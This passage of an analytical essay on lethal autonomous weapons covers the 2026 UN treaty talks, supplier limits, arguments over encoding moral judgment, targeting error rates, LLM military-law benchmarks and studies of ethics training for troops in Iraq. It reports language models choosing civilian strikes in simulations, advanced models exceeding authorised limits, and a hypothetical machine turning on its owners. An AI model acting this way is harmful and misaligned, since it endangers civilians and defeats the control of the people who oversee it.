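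The ICRC's proposals do well by Vallor's standard. Soldiers would still decide whether a man is surrendering or whether the bus has gone back to its route, decisions that require mercy and good perception. A missile-defence system would take over work that people are too slow to do. A rule that only required an officer to approve every target would do worse, since an officer with a minute per target might learn only to press the button. But if a rule kept soldiers humane and still led to more civilian deaths, its supporters would have to justify it by something other than its effect on soldiers' habits.

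### What the experts agreed in September

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had to agree on the "elements of an instrument", which could form the basis of a treaty or something weaker. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block the result. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its December draft, stated that no part of the text had reached consensus until the whole text had.

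The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of weapons and technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, causing "loss of life", without intervention by an operator. The lawyer Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Sari thinks the new phrase is looser. In a network where different sensors and programs take turns to find and check targets, any of them might count as part of the weapon, and states might then have to review the legality of that part as they do for new weapons. The rules could then cover some targeting software, but only if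 it feeds a weapon that attacks without an operator's intervention.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, and lists what was removed from earlier drafts. The final version omits ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, and the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to the laws of war, where earlier drafts covered all international law. The July draft that the ICRC was trying to improve contained neither of the ICRC's requests, the ban on targeting people and the limit to military objectives by nature.

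The lost requirements survive in part. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presenting the report a week later. He said the safeguards rest on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. An army could perhaps meet this with good test results, even if nobody could explain why the weapon made a particular choice. Howard, who asks no more of robots than of people, might accept that. But an investigator would find it harder to reconstruct a mistaken attack without the requirement for traceability.

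Small changes of wording caused some of the longest arguments. The draft read "human judgment and control", and the final text reads "control and human judgment". OhmyNews reports that Egypt objected because a state might now claim to comply just by fitting the machine with a safety device. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted to keep "judgment" first. The United States led the other side, backed by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea.

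Delegates also disagreed over whether to write "the specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". An army might tell a drone to attack men who wear khaki and carry long objects, a profile that would fit a farmer with a khaki shirt and a hoe. Pakistan's delegate argued that if a profile like this counts as a specific group, a machine that picks its own victims from the group could escape the definition. Pakistan and the ICRC wanted the army to have specified the individual targets, not just the group, but the final text kept "the specific group of targets".

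Ireland and Norway did secure one sentence, which says that however an army exercises control, "human beings need to exercise judgement" to decide what measures the law requires, and must then carry those measures out. This might mean restricting where and when a drone flies, or making sure that somebody can stop it if civilians appear. The sentence does not settle whether a person must look at each target, but a commander could not claim that a safety device had exercised that judgement for her.

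Austria's delegate complained at the September meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before adoption, among the session's documents. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, a view close to Arkin's, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. If every state does that, a shared requirement of human control may not rule out much.

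### Agreement to "develop" an instrument

The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach and were able to block it under the consensus rule.

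The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". The experts have two years to produce an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains that a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

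As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution still apply to anyone who uses them. The new mandate goes further than the previous one, because it is for an instrument rather than only its elements, but the disagreement that stopped the talks remains. By September, 70 of the convention's 128 parties (about 55 per cent) supported negotiations, and a few dozen more would make no difference while a single party could still refuse.

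Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside this convention, as states did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after talks within it had disappointed them. The UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, had already asked the parties in resolution 80/57 to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, in one of the Assembly's committees, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument. A treaty made this way could be much stricter, but the states most likely to build these weapons could stay out of it. Russia has said that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive.

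### National policies and suppliers' terms

Until there is a treaty, the limits come mostly from national policy, which a government can change by itself, as the United States set out to do with Directive 3000.09. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". Under that wording, the ministry could decide that in some contexts people may set limits beforehand and leave each attack to the machine. In Geneva, Britain backed the American word order on control and judgment. At the September meeting, its delegate welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but did not call for a binding treaty.

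A supplier can also impose limits through its contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use the AI models of Anthropic, an American developer, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, and he did not claim that machines should never make these decisions. His objection is therefore closer to the ICRC's worry about unpredictable weapons than to Heyns's worry about dignity.

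The Pentagon held that the law and military commanders, not a private company, should decide how to use a lawful tool. On 27 February, the day before the strike on Minab, the defense secretary announced that he would designate Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, and the company later sued. OpenAI, a competitor, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a principle of human responsibility for the use of force.

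The Pentagon had a reasonable point about authority, since voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, who might use contractual limits to block something they want. But a supplier may know better than its customer where its software fails, and if it stays silent, the commander may find out only after an attack. Contractual limits are weak in practice because an army can buy from another supplier. A protocol would apply to every supplier in the states that ratified it, although the United States and Russia could still decline to ratify.

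## Whether moral judgment can be put into software

If software could make moral judgments as well as a good soldier, there would be less reason for a treaty to bar machines from deciding whom to kill, and less reason for armies to keep their officers practiced in making such judgments. To build such software, someone would have to state the relevant norms, or at least teach them to the machine, and the machine would have to perceive the facts those norms depend on. Some philosophers think a machine that did all this would still lack something, because it would not act for moral reasons.

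### The man in the bath

In his memoir of the First World War, Robert Graves describes seeing, through a telescopic sight, a German soldier taking a bath about 700 yards away. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who was a better shot, and the sergeant killed him. Graves and the sergeant both acted within the law, since the German was an enemy combatant who had not surrendered.

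Suppose an engineer wants a drone to hold fire in situations like the one that made Graves reluctant to shoot. She could forbid attacks on naked enemies, but that would also protect a man swimming out to mine a bridge. She could forbid attacks on enemies who are washing, but that would not protect the soldier George Orwell declined to shoot in the Spanish Civil War, who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. If she added a rule for that case, it would still not cover a soldier lighting a cigarette.

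The philosopher John McDowell made the general point in 1979. However subtle a code of conduct is, he wrote, cases will turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and doubts that moral judgment relies on general principles at all. In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used this tradition against autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), a philosophy blog, reduces their argument to three lines:

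1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. People cannot codify moral judgment.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

Most moral philosophers would accept some version of the second line. Even those who believe in firm principles usually admit that seeing which one applies takes judgment. Wood and Rebera, who want commanders to rely on practical judgment when they use opaque systems, add that something important can stop a person who was not looking for it. Graves, for example, was looking for Germans to shoot when he noticed that one of them was having a bath.

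They also suggest that if people could codify this sensitivity, somebody would probably have put it into the machines already. This argument is weaker, because for decades nobody could write down rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, and then engineers built software that learned to do it from examples.

### Does the argument apply to systems that learn?

The argument seems to use "codify" in two senses. McDowell meant rules that a person can state and follow. A trained neural network is also a kind of code, but nobody wrote its millions of weights as principles or can read them that way. The evidence that people cannot codify moral judgment concerns only rules of McDowell's kind, so it does not rule out a program that matches a good person's judgments.

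Purves, Jenkins and Strawser relied partly on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that a list of instructions could reproduce people's tacit knowledge. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions objects that they overlooked machine learning. They wanted an objection that would hold for all future AI, and they answered a similar criticism by saying that their claims, if true, are true in principle. That is a fair reply, but the blog is right that the claims are very uncertain, and few governments would ban a weapon because of a disputed thesis about moral judgment.

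Learning from examples has difficulties too. Somebody has to label the examples, and Graves and his sergeant would have disagreed about how to label the man in the bath. Examples are also scarce, because armies keep far better records of the shots their soldiers take than of the ones they decide not to take. A network trained on a handful of cases like the bather's might learn that bare skin means "hold fire" and so fail to target the swimmer with the mine.

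*Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) argues that a learning machine fills the gaps between its examples with best guesses, which become less reliable as situations become less familiar. It may also pick up the prejudices in its data and make them seem scientifically neutral. One remedy would be to let people correct the machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots are certain to make mistakes, and that a useful one should therefore be able to interpret people's blame and respond to it. A machine might learn from blame something that nobody had managed to write down, but in war the blame would usually come after someone had died.

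Another common suggestion, that the machine refer hard cases to a person, would not help the naked soldier, because targeting software would not flag him as a hard case. He is in the enemy's trench, he is not surrendering, and no civilians are near. The software would probably give him a higher confidence score than most of its targets.

The codifiability argument is therefore strong against the hope that a list like the one in Arkin's ethical governor could contain all of moral judgment. Arkin did not need that much, because he wanted his robots to obey the law of war, most of which lawyers have already written down. For systems that learn, the argument is a reason for doubt, which testing might confirm or remove.

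### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had another objection, which would apply even to a machine that never chose a wrong target. It runs roughly like this:

1. People who kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must take something to count in favour of the act, and this requires beliefs or similar attitudes.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
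4. So there is always a serious moral objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill, though other considerations can outweigh it.

The best example from Purves and his colleagues is a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. When a country populated mostly by that group invades his own, he enlists. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, but he does it out of hatred. Most people will feel that something is wrong here, although he behaves no differently from the soldier beside him. An autonomous weapon is more like another of their characters, a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules without caring about the reasons behind them. Some people like this will always get into armies, but a state that recruited them on purpose would be doing something worse, and Purves and his colleagues think buying autonomous weapons resembles such recruitment.

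They accept the odd result that the objection applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from children but not to an ordinary landmine, because only the first chooses its victims. They still think the more discriminating mine would be an improvement, since it would spare the children. The objection is therefore one consideration among several, and a large enough gain in accuracy would outweigh it.

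*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers are not ideal ones. It argues that a weapon which cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Whether this follows depends on how bad the wrong reasons are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 per cent of soldiers act for the right reasons and 5 per cent out of hatred. Count a killing for the right reason as 1, a killing for no reason as 0, and a killing from hatred as −*w*. The troops then score:

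0.95 − 0.05*w*

This falls below the machine's score of 0 only if *w* is greater than 19. Somebody should therefore prefer the machine only if they think hatred makes a killing that much worse, and otherwise should prefer the troops. The reply shows that human imperfection matters, but does not settle the question by itself.

Accuracy is the stronger consideration. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who is slow and often misreads the battlefield, and so picks a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time. A machine with no moral reasons does so 5 per cent of the time. In 100 attacks, the machine would hit 15 fewer inappropriate targets. It would be hard to justify the soldier's extra mistakes to the families of those killed by saying that the soldier had better reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that machines may make fewer errors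 of fact and fewer practical errors, such as firing too late. They claim only that machines will still make moral errors.

In the collection edited by Lucas and colleagues, the philosopher Leonard Kahn judges a weapon by its conduct alone. On his account, an attack in a just war shows basic respect for human dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from others, does not target noncombatants and minimises incidental harm to them. A machine meets this standard if it acts as a responsible combatant would, whatever is going on inside it. Kahn leaves open whether any machine can. His standard seems right for civilians near the target, whose main need is not to be hit.

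Knowing a person's reasons still helps predict what he will do next, which a standard based on conduct can miss. A soldier who spares civilians because he cares about them will probably also spare them in a situation his orders don't cover, but nobody can be sure of that if he spares them only because he was ordered to. An army cannot use this method on a machine that has no reasons, so it needs other evidence of how the machine will behave in new situations.

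### Acting autonomously and having autonomy

Bellaby thinks the debate confuses two kinds of machine. The first acts autonomously, making decisions without supervision but within a framework that people gave it. It remains an instrument of its operators' will even if it learned most of its behaviour. The second has autonomy, which means it could examine its own basic principles, disagree with them and replace them, and could then take responsibility for what it did.

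Bellaby thinks armies should use neither. If a machine acts autonomously, commanders and politicians are responsible for killings they could neither control nor reasonably predict. The machine might also refuse to fight for them. If it started from a right to life and counted everybody equally, it might conclude that killing its owners would do the least harm. No army would want such a weapon, and Bellaby thinks the technology is "lightyears away".

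Part of this argument supports the other side. If the weapon is an extension of its operators, then perhaps the reasons that matter are theirs, and a commander who activates it to stop an invasion has a good reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could answer that this is a reason for sending the weapon out, but that nobody had a reason for killing the particular man it found.

Bellaby also sets the standard for autonomy very high. His machine would have to be able to question every assumption, including those it used to question the others. No human being does that. A soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners is usually applying a few convictions he did not choose, without having re-examined the foundations of ethics. A weapon could similarly have a fixed set of limits and some freedom to judge within them. It would not be a moral agent in Bellaby's sense, but it would not have to turn on its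 owners either. The problem of responsibility without control would remain, and would get worse the less its operators could predict its behavior.

### What a 5 per cent error rate means

The machine with the 5 per cent error rate is hypothetical. Real recognition software might achieve that rate in a test and still be wrong about most of the people it identifies as combatants, if few of the people present are combatants.

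Imagine a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100, or 1 per cent, are combatants without uniforms. A drone's software classifies everyone it sees. It correctly identifies 95 per cent of combatants and 95 per cent of civilians. With these invented figures, the results are:

| | Flagged as combatant | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilians | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
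| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. The software has flagged 590 people, and only 95 of them, or 16 per cent, are combatants. About five out of six are civilians. The general formula, in which *p* is the share of combatants in the population, *s* the share of combatants the software catches and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, is:

share of flagged people who are combatants = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

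On a front line where half the people in view are combatants, the same software would be right about 95 per cent of those it flagged, because civilians make up a smaller share of the people in view. To match that figure in the town, it would have to cut its false alarms from one civilian in 20 to about one in 2,000.

Any rule that permits an attack above a certain level of confidence has a serious problem if the software overstates its confidence. Suppose engineers trained the software on footage in which half the people were combatants, and it was then used in a town where far fewer were. It might report a 0.95 probability that a man there was a combatant when the true probability was 0.16, and an ethical governor with a threshold of 0.95 would permit the attack.

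A second look would help if its mistakes were independent of those in the first. The software would then flag about 90 combatants and 25 civilians twice, so 78 per cent of the people flagged twice would be combatants. But if the software flagged a civilian the first time because a hoe looks like a rifle, it will probably make the same mistake again.

A rifleman who shot everybody who looked suspicious would also kill mostly civilians, and a fair comparison would have to measure the error rates of soldiers and machines in the same place. A good soldier does not shoot on suspicion alone. He may wait, shout a warning, or ask somebody who knows the neighbourhood. Arkin would point out that a robot could wait too, and at less risk.

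Distinction depends on more than appearance, so better cameras would not solve everything. A herder with a rifle may be guarding his goats. A fighter who is badly wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, even though he is wearing the same clothes. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting and regains it afterwards. Bellaby cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who wrote in 2012 that the available sensors could detect a human being but reveal little else about him. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, but a better picture of the herder still doesn't show what he intends.

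In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons against insurgents, or against infantry in towns, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But he finds no proof that the weapons are inherently unable to discriminate, or that every narrow use against particular kinds of target would be wrong. The confusion matrix supports his view, because very few civilians drive tanks, so a small error rate harms far fewer of them when the target is a tank.

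### Why nobody can program "excessive"

Proportionality requires estimating civilian harm before judging whether it is excessive, and software can help with the estimate. Given the weapon, the building and the time of day, it can predict how many people will probably die, and may do so better than a tired officer.

The military advantage is harder to assess because it depends on the commander's plan and changes with events. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal when enemy tanks are about to cross it and almost nothing two hours later, when they are on the other side. The machine would need to have the plan and detect when it had changed. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) similarly argues that the results of decision-support software have to be weighed against the current situation and the risks of responding, which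 will usually involve a person.

Somebody then has to compare the two, although they have no common unit. A commander can decide beforehand how much of one justifies a given amount of the other, as with the levels of permitted damage in Arkin's prototype. But if circumstances change in a way she did not foresee, the machine will keep applying a judgment she would no longer make.

Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons published between 2013 and 2023. They report that attempts to translate rules of engagement and humanitarian law into software had mostly failed because the rules are so complex, and that no practical method existed for imitating the qualitative judgment that proportionality requires. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, had already concluded that no known ethical governor could make the necessary inference.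 Both conclusions predate the newest language models, which can at least discuss the relevant factors in ordinary words.

### Three ways to put a norm into a machine

The oldest technique is to write explicit constraints. Nallur distinguishes constraints, which define what must never happen, from rules, which usually define what a system may do in a given context. If the software enforces a constraint correctly, its designers can be mathematically certain that the system will never enter the forbidden state, at least as the system represents the world. But designers have to choose the constraints beforehand. Early governors built on formal logic also struggled with even simple contradictions between rules.

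Small errors in software that applies moral rules can have large effects. Nallur describes an experiment by Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield, who gave a small humanoid robot a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tell a robot to protect people first, obey them second and preserve itself third. Every few seconds, the robot's software predicted the results of its next action and interrupted any plan that would break a law. Nallur warns that one typo in the numbers that rank the laws could have completely reversed the robot's priorities.

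Formal verification can catch such errors. Engineers build a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and a program called a model checker examines every situation that can arise in the model. Twenty facts that may each be true or false produce 1,048,576 combinations. No team could test-fly them all, but a computer can check them quickly. In 2016 Louise Dennis and colleagues applied this method to the plans of an autonomous aircraft. According to Nallur, they verified that any plan the aircraft selected would violate no ethical concern or, if every available plan violated one, would violate as little as possible.

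This was an advance on testing only a few examples. But the proof applies only to the model, and Nallur objects that the method assumed a single context that the designers had foreseen. This assumption fails in a changing environment. Engineers could have proved that a missile would never attack anything its database listed as a school, and the proof would still have been valid when the missile hit the school in Minab, because the database listed that school as a military facility.

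Developers can instead train language models on principles written in ordinary language. In one version, which the AI company Anthropic called constitutional AI, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the revised answers. The principles can be as vague as the ones people use, and the model can apply them to a situation that nobody listed. Given a description of the man in the bath, a good model could probably explain why a soldier might hesitate.

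Engineers can't guarantee that a language model will follow a moral principle. They can't check every sentence it might receive, and they can't inspect its weights to find out whether it has adopted the principle or only learned to talk about it. A model may also explain a principle correctly and then recommend something that violates it. A sensible design might use a language model to interpret the situation and a short list of verified constraints to limit what the system can do, but the constraints would still depend on the model's description of the facts.

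### How language models did on tests

Researchers have begun to test language models on military questions. The simplest tests check whether a model knows the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) draws its questions from military documents, including rules of engagement and the Pentagon's Joint Ethics Regulation. One question is about how much force a unit may use in self-defence. The correct answer is that the force may exceed the means and intensity of the hostile act, but its nature, duration and scope must not exceed what is required. Another is about how an ethics official should answer a request for information on a senior officer's financial disclosure.

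The question about force uses "proportionality" in the self-defence sense, which limits how strongly a unit may respond to a threat. It doesn't mention civilians, so a model could answer it correctly without being able to weigh a family's lives against the destruction of a bridge. Multiple-choice questions also state the relevant facts and include the right answer among the options, neither of which happens on a battlefield.

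Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, set a harder test. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a course of action. Some scenarios involved human shields, cultural sites or military objectives beside protected buildings. Two experts in military law annotated each one. The main legal measure was:

compliance score = compliant decisions / opportunities to break a constraint

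A separate measure recorded whether the model mentioned the constraints that applied, since a model can obey a rule by luck or mention it and then ignore it.

The leading closed models mostly stayed within the law, in the researchers' judgment, but small models designed to run on a device in the field broke it at rates approaching 70 per cent. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed information from the scenarios or compressed the models to four bits per weight. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering reduced inadvertent violations. Li and colleagues conclude that current models are not ready for autonomous use in high-stakes tactical situations.

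The result for small models may matter most for autonomous weapons. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot consult a large model in a data centre, so it has to rely on one small enough to run on board. Drones that cannot reach an operator may therefore also have the worst models. However, small models are improving, and a specialised one might do better than the general-purpose models in a test like this.

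The test has limits. The scenarios describe the situation in words, so the models did not have to recognise anybody from a blurred image. The researchers also used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to settle conflicts between historical sources, although people reviewed the scenarios afterwards. Even experts may disagree about whether a particular attack would have been proportionate.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 play nations in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. Over several turns, the models chose from a catalogue of actions. All three chose to attack civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. An army choosing between these two models would also be choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how readily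 its software selects civilian targets.

The models also chose strikes more harmful to civilians as a crisis went on. Drinkall gave each possible strike a simulated number of civilian casualties, using a measure adapted from military doctrine. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones, a change that a test made up of separate questions would not detect.

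These numbers do not predict what a military system would do today. Developers have since replaced all three models with more capable ones, and the versions Drinkall tested had no special military training. He says that he is not trying to predict how adapted military systems would behave, and that strategic decisions rarely have a single correct answer. He also attached the casualty figures to the actions as labels, so the study shows what the models chose from labeled options, not whether they could have foreseen the harm.

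Newer models would probably do better on a written test of the law, but a model that can state a limit correctly may still exceed it. Developers reported in 2026 that some of their most advanced models did not reliably stay within their authorised limits.

### Measuring how hard the decision is

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). It aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a proposed use of an autonomous system is, and how ready a given system is for a use of that difficulty. Its contractors are meant to generate many variations of a scenario and make them gradually harder. DARPA says the programme is not building weapons. The programme's published description includes no scores for any system.

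A measure of difficulty would be useful even if nobody trusted a machine with the difficult cases. It could help a commander decide where to activate a weapon and notice when an easy situation was becoming difficult, for example because refugees had started using the road.

The man in the bath would be a good test case for such a programme because the law allowed killing him, so a test of legal compliance would not penalise a machine that did it. DARPA's interest in military values, as well as law, could leave room for such cases. But a benchmark needs correct answers, and somebody would have to decide whether Graves or his sergeant was right.

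## Whether ethics training changes what soldiers do

Those who would rely on the operator's character have to show that an army can make its people behave better, and the usual method is ethics training. Training can change soldiers' knowledge, attitudes and conduct. A soldier might learn that he must report the killing of a civilian, agree that he should, and still keep quiet when the killer is a friend. Researchers can measure knowledge and attitudes with a questionnaire, but conduct in war is much harder to observe.

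### What American troops admitted in Iraq

In 2006 a team of US Army mental health specialists surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). Commanders had asked the team to add ethics questions for the first time, so that the Army could improve its training. Arkin uses this survey, known as MHAT IV, to argue that robots could behave better than people.

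The torture figures in the table come from the Los Angeles Times article *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and the other figures come from Arkin's list of the findings.

| What troops said | Kind of evidence | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | Attitude | 47% | 38% |
| Torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life | Attitude | 41% | 44% |
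| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | Attitude | 55% | 40% |
| Had training, but still faced situations in which they did not know how to respond | Knowledge | 28% | 31% |
| Had hit or kicked a noncombatant, or damaged property, unnecessarily | Conduct | about 10% | about 10% |

Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, "even when trained". The survey does not support that last phrase, because nearly everyone in an army gets some training in the laws of war and the researchers had no untrained troops for comparison. The training might have achieved nothing or prevented much worse conduct.

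The Associated Press reported that the researchers chose units that had seen the most combat. The results therefore probably overstate misconduct among American troops in Iraq as a whole. However, the published questions about conduct covered insults, blows, damage to property, and units that changed or ignored the rules of engagement, but not unlawful killing, which matters most in a comparison with armed robots.

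Nobody checked the troops' survey answers. They may have hidden what they did, even though the survey was anonymous, and each had to decide for himself whether a kick had been "necessary".

At a press briefing, the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, defended the troops by saying that those who had these thoughts did not act on them and did not mistreat any noncombatants (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). This is hard to reconcile with the tenth of troops who said they had mistreated noncombatants. But she was right that thoughts and actions can differ. About two in five soldiers would have allowed torture to save a comrade, while 6 per cent said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant without need.

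Published versions of the results also disagree. Arkin's list implies that 55 per cent of soldiers would have reported the killing or injury of an innocent person, but a later paper by Army doctors gives 44 per cent for the same survey. The reason is unclear, so small differences between such surveys should not carry much weight.

### Ninety minutes of film clips

The Army repeated the survey in 2007 and got similar answers about misconduct. The general commanding the division in central Iraq then ordered a training programme for all his soldiers. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed the programme in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

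The division's psychiatrist led the team that designed the programme, which included a lawyer, a surgeon, a chaplain and a personnel officer. Soldiers had said that PowerPoint briefings did not work and that they wanted to hear from their own leaders. The team therefore built a 60-to-90-minute session around short clips from war films and had leaders teach it. Senior leaders taught the leaders below them, who taught the next level down, until the session had reached everyone. Soldiers discussed the clips in small groups with the people they fought beside. Each leader had a script but could connect it to what the unit was facing that week.

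In a clip from *Platoon*, soldiers search a village just after a battle. The group discussed how stress leads to excessive force, and which warning signs to look for, such as cursing, pointless destruction and the killing of animals. With a 25-second clip from *Black Hawk Down*, the group considered the problem of deciding whether a child is a combatant. Other sessions covered looting, wounded enemies, the rules of engagement and reporting a comrade.

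The designers had noticed that much of the literature dealt with prisoners, medical care or agonising dilemmas, such as whether to shoot a child who might give away a secret patrol. They concentrated instead on situations soldiers met every day. This seems sensible, since a soldier is much more likely to be tempted to smash up a house than to face such a dilemma.

The first survey took place three or four months into the brigade's 15-month deployment, and the training followed at seven or eight months. The second survey came three or four months after that. These are some of the results:

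| | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | | |
| Met situations in which they did not know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| **Attitudes** | | |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Torture should be allowed to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| **Conduct** | | |
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
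| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a member of their unit mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |

Attitudes improved greatly, but more than a third of the soldiers still did not say they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person. Some of the changes in conduct were also substantial, and the fall in property damage was much too large to be due to sampling error.

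The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, because it rests on 24 soldiers before the training and 14 after, though the training may still have had an effect on violence. A study would need about 750 soldiers in each sample, nearly twice as many as this one had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 6 to 3 per cent. Serious misconduct is rarer still and would require even larger samples, which is one reason researchers so often measure attitudes instead.

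After the training, 12 soldiers said they had stopped a comrade from mistreating somebody, down from 20 before. But the number who had seen any mistreatment also fell, from 34 to 12, so there was less to stop. These figures are consistent with soldiers intervening more often when they had the chance, though the numbers are very small and the soldiers who saw mistreatment may not have been the same ones who stopped it.

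### How much credit does the training deserve?

The study had no control group. Every brigade in the division received the training, and the two surveys covered different soldiers from the same brigade at different points in the war. Anything else that changed between the surveys could have caused some of the improvement.

The amount of fighting may well have changed. Warner and colleagues found that combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, and they argued that the second sample had seen at least as much of it as the first. But soldiers reported all the combat they had seen during the deployment, and the second sample had been in Iraq about seven months longer. The share who had come under attack or ambush was still nearly the same, at 50 per cent in the first sample and 51 per cent in the second. If those figures cover the whole deployment, relatively few soldiers first came under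 attack or ambush in the later months. The second survey asked about misconduct only in the most recent three months, when the brigade may have seen less fighting. Violence in Iraq as a whole fell sharply between the summer of 2007 and early 2008.

The figures do not prove this, because they do not show how often the same soldiers came under attack again. Some other combat experiences had become more common, including firing a weapon, which rose from 19 to 26 per cent.

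Warner and colleagues also pointed out that longer deployments generally went with more misconduct, so a brigade should have behaved worse over time. That is a good argument, but across Iraq in 2007 reported misconduct rose for about nine or ten months and then declined, and combat did not explain the decline. The second survey took place during the decline. The decline probably cannot account for the whole improvement, since misconduct would have had to fall below its level in the early months, but it makes the training's effect harder to estimate.

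Soldiers who had behaved badly might also have refused to take part. Of the 500 soldiers invited to the second survey, 79 declined. Refusals alone could explain the whole drop in reported property damage only if about 47 of those 79 were guilty of it, which seems unlikely.

A more worrying possibility is that the training taught soldiers how to answer the survey. During the session, leaders presented results from earlier surveys, including how few soldiers were willing to report a comrade. Three months later, the soldiers answered the same questions anonymously, so they had little to gain by pretending, but they knew which answers their leaders wanted. This affects the attitude questions most. Soldiers' reports of unnecessary property damage are a little more reliable, because a soldier who has learned restraint should, if anything, count more of his own actions as unnecessary.

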